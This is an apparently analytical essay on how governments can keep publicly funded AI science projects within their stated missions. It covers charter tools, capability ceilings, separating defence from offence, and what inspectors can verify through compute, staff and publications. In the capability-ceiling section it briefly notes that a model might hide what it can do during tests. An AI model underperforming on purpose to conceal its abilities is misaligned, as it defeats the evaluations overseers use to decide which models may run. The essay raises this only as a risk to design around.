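Regions benefit from any project that brings them a building or a research grant. This is a large advantage for programmes such as Genesis and for Europe's seven planned gigafactories, because legislators can show voters what the money bought. It also makes such projects hard to end, because the laboratory, its staff and their political representatives will still be there after the last dataset is complete.

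Defence ministries gain from a race, but they can also gain from bounded science if they are allowed to use the results. They will therefore tend to support AI for materials or cyber defence and oppose a CERN-style ban on military work. Smaller states can't expect to win a race, so they have more to gain from bounded projects, where they can use an open dataset or join a laboratory whose members share the cost. Canada and Germany could afford to fund LawZero, and their ministers could tell voters that the money served sovereignty and industry.

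Missions whose benefits are spread thinly lose out under this arrangement. Almost everyone uses software written in C, yet the plan to rewrite it has attracted philanthropic grants and little sign of the federal money proposed for it. Genesis, which gives money to universities and laboratories across the country, has nearly 300 projects. Two cases do not prove much, and Genesis could draw on existing budgets. But they fit the expectation that governments will adopt a bounded mission most readily when it has domestic recipients, and least readily when it restricts a powerful company or ministry.

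### Seven ways to hold a project to its mission

A government that adopts a bounded mission can use several tools to protect the mission from later governments, budget pressure and its own changes of mind. Most of these tools protect only one or two of the mission's four limits, which cover its goal, capability, means and resources.

| Tool | Limit it protects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | Goal and means | CERN's Convention |
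| Finishing condition | Goal | OpenBind's target for new measurements |
| Capability ceiling | Capability | Proposed for MAGIC; LawZero restricts the design instead |
| Duty to publish | Means | DARPA's rule that finalists release their systems |
| Separate budget | Money | CERN's individual programmes |
| Expiry date | Time | Safeguarded AI, due to end in late 2027 |
| Outside inspection | All four, given enough access | Proposed in Belfield's plan for an international agency |

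A purpose clause tells staff and auditors what the money is for, and it works only if it is hard to change. One member state can block an amendment to CERN's ban on military work, whereas a president can replace an executive order in an afternoon. A clause should also contain one purpose or specify which one takes priority. The charter of the Super Intelligence Force requires plans for responding to AI threats "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". If officials found a threat that only a new regulation could stop, they could cite the charter to justify either adopting the regulation or rejecting it.

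One government body can also take on another's purpose. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) analyses a Justice Department memorandum of 13 October that created a task force to work with Clayton's. Most of the new task force's duties are ordinary coordination, such as keeping prosecutors from interfering with one another's work and advising them on how to charge misuse of AI. But the memorandum bases the task force on the president's directive that America continue to lead the world, and one of its duties is to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". A science programme could take on the purpose of racing other countries in the same way, even if its tasks stayed the same.

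DARPA's contest is the best example of a project that ended when it was supposed to. The agency later offered to pay for work on real software, but that was a separate decision with its own budget and purpose, so success did not turn the contest into a permanent programme. Genesis is less protected against becoming permanent because officials can add to its list of challenges before anyone has finished the first ones. A charter could require officials to publish the starting measurement for each challenge before work begins, and to report on an old challenge before they add a new one.

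Governments seem less willing to adopt a capability ceiling than any other limit on a project's mission. Genesis and Europe's gigafactories have no ceiling, and EUROPA's size requirement is only a minimum. Governments are probably reluctant because a ceiling becomes harder to keep when rivals advance, while a duty to publish or an expiry date stays about as easy to keep as before.

A ceiling on training compute is easy to check but becomes looser as algorithms improve. A ceiling on tested ability does not have this problem, but staff can apply it only after they have trained the model, and a model might hide what it can do. A sensible charter would use the compute ceiling to decide which training runs may start and the ability ceiling to decide which models staff may keep using. The person who requests an exception should not be the one who approves it.

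A duty to publish helps outsiders see whether a project's work still matches its mission, and it makes secret military work somewhat harder to combine with open research. But publication can also help attackers. A project that finds software flaws could immediately publish its budget, its list of tasks and the number of flaws found, and describe each flaw only after it has been fixed. Outsiders would then know roughly what the staff were doing.

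A separate budget shows whether a project is growing and prevents managers from quietly moving money between missions. It works less well when much of the support isn't money. By November 2026, companies had promised Genesis contributions worth $2.5 billion, over nine times the $265 million in clearly new funds that Congress provided in 2025. Even if the companies overvalued their computing, a limit on the appropriation would not limit the compute available to the mission, so the budget would have to count donated chips and model access too.

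Giving civilian work its own budget does not stop weapons designers from using the same tools. An accountant could confirm that no civilian money from Genesis had paid for weapons research and still not know how much the weapons designers had gained from civilian software.

Safeguarded AI has kept its planned end date, but the date did not prevent a change to its original goal. The change was probably a good decision, and ARIA explained it publicly. A sponsor that wants to allow changes like this one, but not every change, could require someone other than the director to decide whether the programme should adopt the new goal or end early.

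An expiry date also needs a rule that the project ends unless somebody renews it. American science programmes often run under stopgap laws that extend last year's budget, so they can continue without anyone reassessing whether they are worthwhile.

**Outside inspection.** Outside inspectors can find violations of the other six rules, provided that the rules exist. The European Commission moved from a research council to computing centres and then to a sovereign model without breaking any charter, because the original idea never had one. Scientists who objected could say only that the new plan did not resemble CERN. Inspectors also need to report to someone who can cut off the project's funding. If they answer to the project's own minister, the problems they find may go uncorrected, particularly if the minister caused them.

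If a government could insist on only three of these tools, the best combination would probably be a finishing condition, a capability ceiling and an expiry date written into law. The first two define what the project may do, and the third forces a public decision if officials want to do more. For a project that handles software flaws or pathogens, inspection would matter more than the expiry date.

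### Telling defence from offence

A charter can restrain a project's own staff without reassuring other governments. Rivals are alarmed by a project whose purpose is to get ahead of them. Semafor describes a paper in which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and two AI executives argue that an American programme to reach superintelligence first might provoke a pre-emptive strike from China. They expect rivals to sabotage any such programme, in a stalemate similar to nuclear deterrence. A bounded project gives rivals less reason to attack or sabotage it, but only if they believe it will stay within its bounds.

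Biological defence is the standard example of why a government might not hold to a defensive mission. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows countries to keep dangerous organisms for protective and other peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory is legal can depend on what its staff intend. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then ran an enormous weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation. In 2001 American journalists revealed that the US government had tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to produce a more potent form of anthrax. Officials said they needed to understand the threat, which may well have been true, but a foreign intelligence agency would have struggled to distinguish this work from the early stages of a weapons programme.

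The convention has no inspectors, and talks on adding inspections collapsed the same year after the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. The same objection will arise for AI, because AI companies' most valuable secret is a file that a visitor could copy.

Defenders who use AI to find software flaws, like those who work in a biodefence laboratory, must do most of the attacker's work to learn what needs protecting. Once a flaw is found, a defender reports it and helps to repair it, while an attacker keeps it secret. A government could therefore make its defensive purpose more believable by promising to report every flaw within a fixed time, including flaws in software that its rivals use. This promise would be more convincing than a statement of good intentions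 because each repair would remove a flaw the government might have exploited against those rivals.

Governments cannot make an equivalent promise for every defensive technology. A model that predicts how a virus will evolve can help design vaccines or more dangerous viruses, and publishing the vaccine does not show what else the model produced. It is much easier to explain to a suspicious neighbouring state that air filters and memory-safe code are defensive.

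### What inspectors could see

Inspectors would have four main kinds of evidence about a project. Each would tell them something useful and leave a gap.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute use | The largest model the project could have trained | A model trained elsewhere and adapted cheaply |
| Staff | Whether the team matches the stated work | What a general AI researcher does next |
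| Publications | Whether a field of work has suddenly gone quiet | Results that staff never intended to publish |
| Funded tasks | Whether grants match the mission | Secret grants, or a second use for the results |

Compute gives the firmest evidence because inspectors can use arithmetic to rule out some training runs. Suppose they count 10,000 chips in a data centre, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the threshold in Forethought's plan, would take about eight years. Without reading any code, the inspectors could be confident that nobody had completed such a run there in the past year, as long as the centre had not shared the work with others.

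The same centre could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, MAGIC's limit, in just under three days. To rule that out, inspectors would need records of how the chips were used all year. Operators could falsify those records, so governments need tamper-resistant ways to verify computing.

Even perfect records of training would not show how people used a general model afterwards. An army could take a finished research assistant or a downloaded model, give it military documents and use it to plan operations, with very little further training. Inspectors might see that chips were running a model, but they could not tell what people had asked it without reading the conversations, which few governments would allow. A bounded project is easier to verify if it produces a narrow model, because a model trained only on particle collisions, for example, is of little use to an army.

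Inspectors also cannot search places they don't know about. RAND researchers, in criticism of Schmidt's paper summarised by Semafor, pointed out that countries struggled to find out how far their rivals had got with nuclear weapons, and that progress in AI software will be harder to see. This objection applies more to detecting a secret race project than to checking an open scientific one, whose sponsor wants to show outsiders around. But inspectors who find nothing wrong with the open project learn little about whether the same government also has a secret one.

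An inspection can help even if it is inconclusive. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a defensive programme conceals an offensive one. If purely defensive programmes pass an inspection 90% of the time and those that conceal offensive work pass 40% of the time, a pass should reduce the rival's estimate to about 31%. The rival would still have doubts, but it might delay a matching programme or accept a second inspection. If programmes that conceal offensive work could pass 80% of the time, the estimate would fall only to 47%, and the inspection would hardly be worth doing. A weak inspection can even be harmful if politicians treat a pass as proof.

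Clark argues that the United States and the Soviet Union found ways to discuss nuclear weapons while competing, and that governments can do the same with AI. The comparison is encouraging, but missiles and silos are much easier to count than copies of a model.

A government that still seeks an advantage in AI may have its own reasons to fund better inspection. RAND's strategy for the United States, as summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, aims to secure American advantage while keeping other options open. It includes technology to verify possible agreements and better knowledge of advanced AI and compute at home and abroad. An American official who expects no agreement could support this work just to learn more about China. If relations later improved, the two governments would already have some of the tools they needed, but China would have to be able to examine those tools and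 satisfy itself that they weren't a means of spying.
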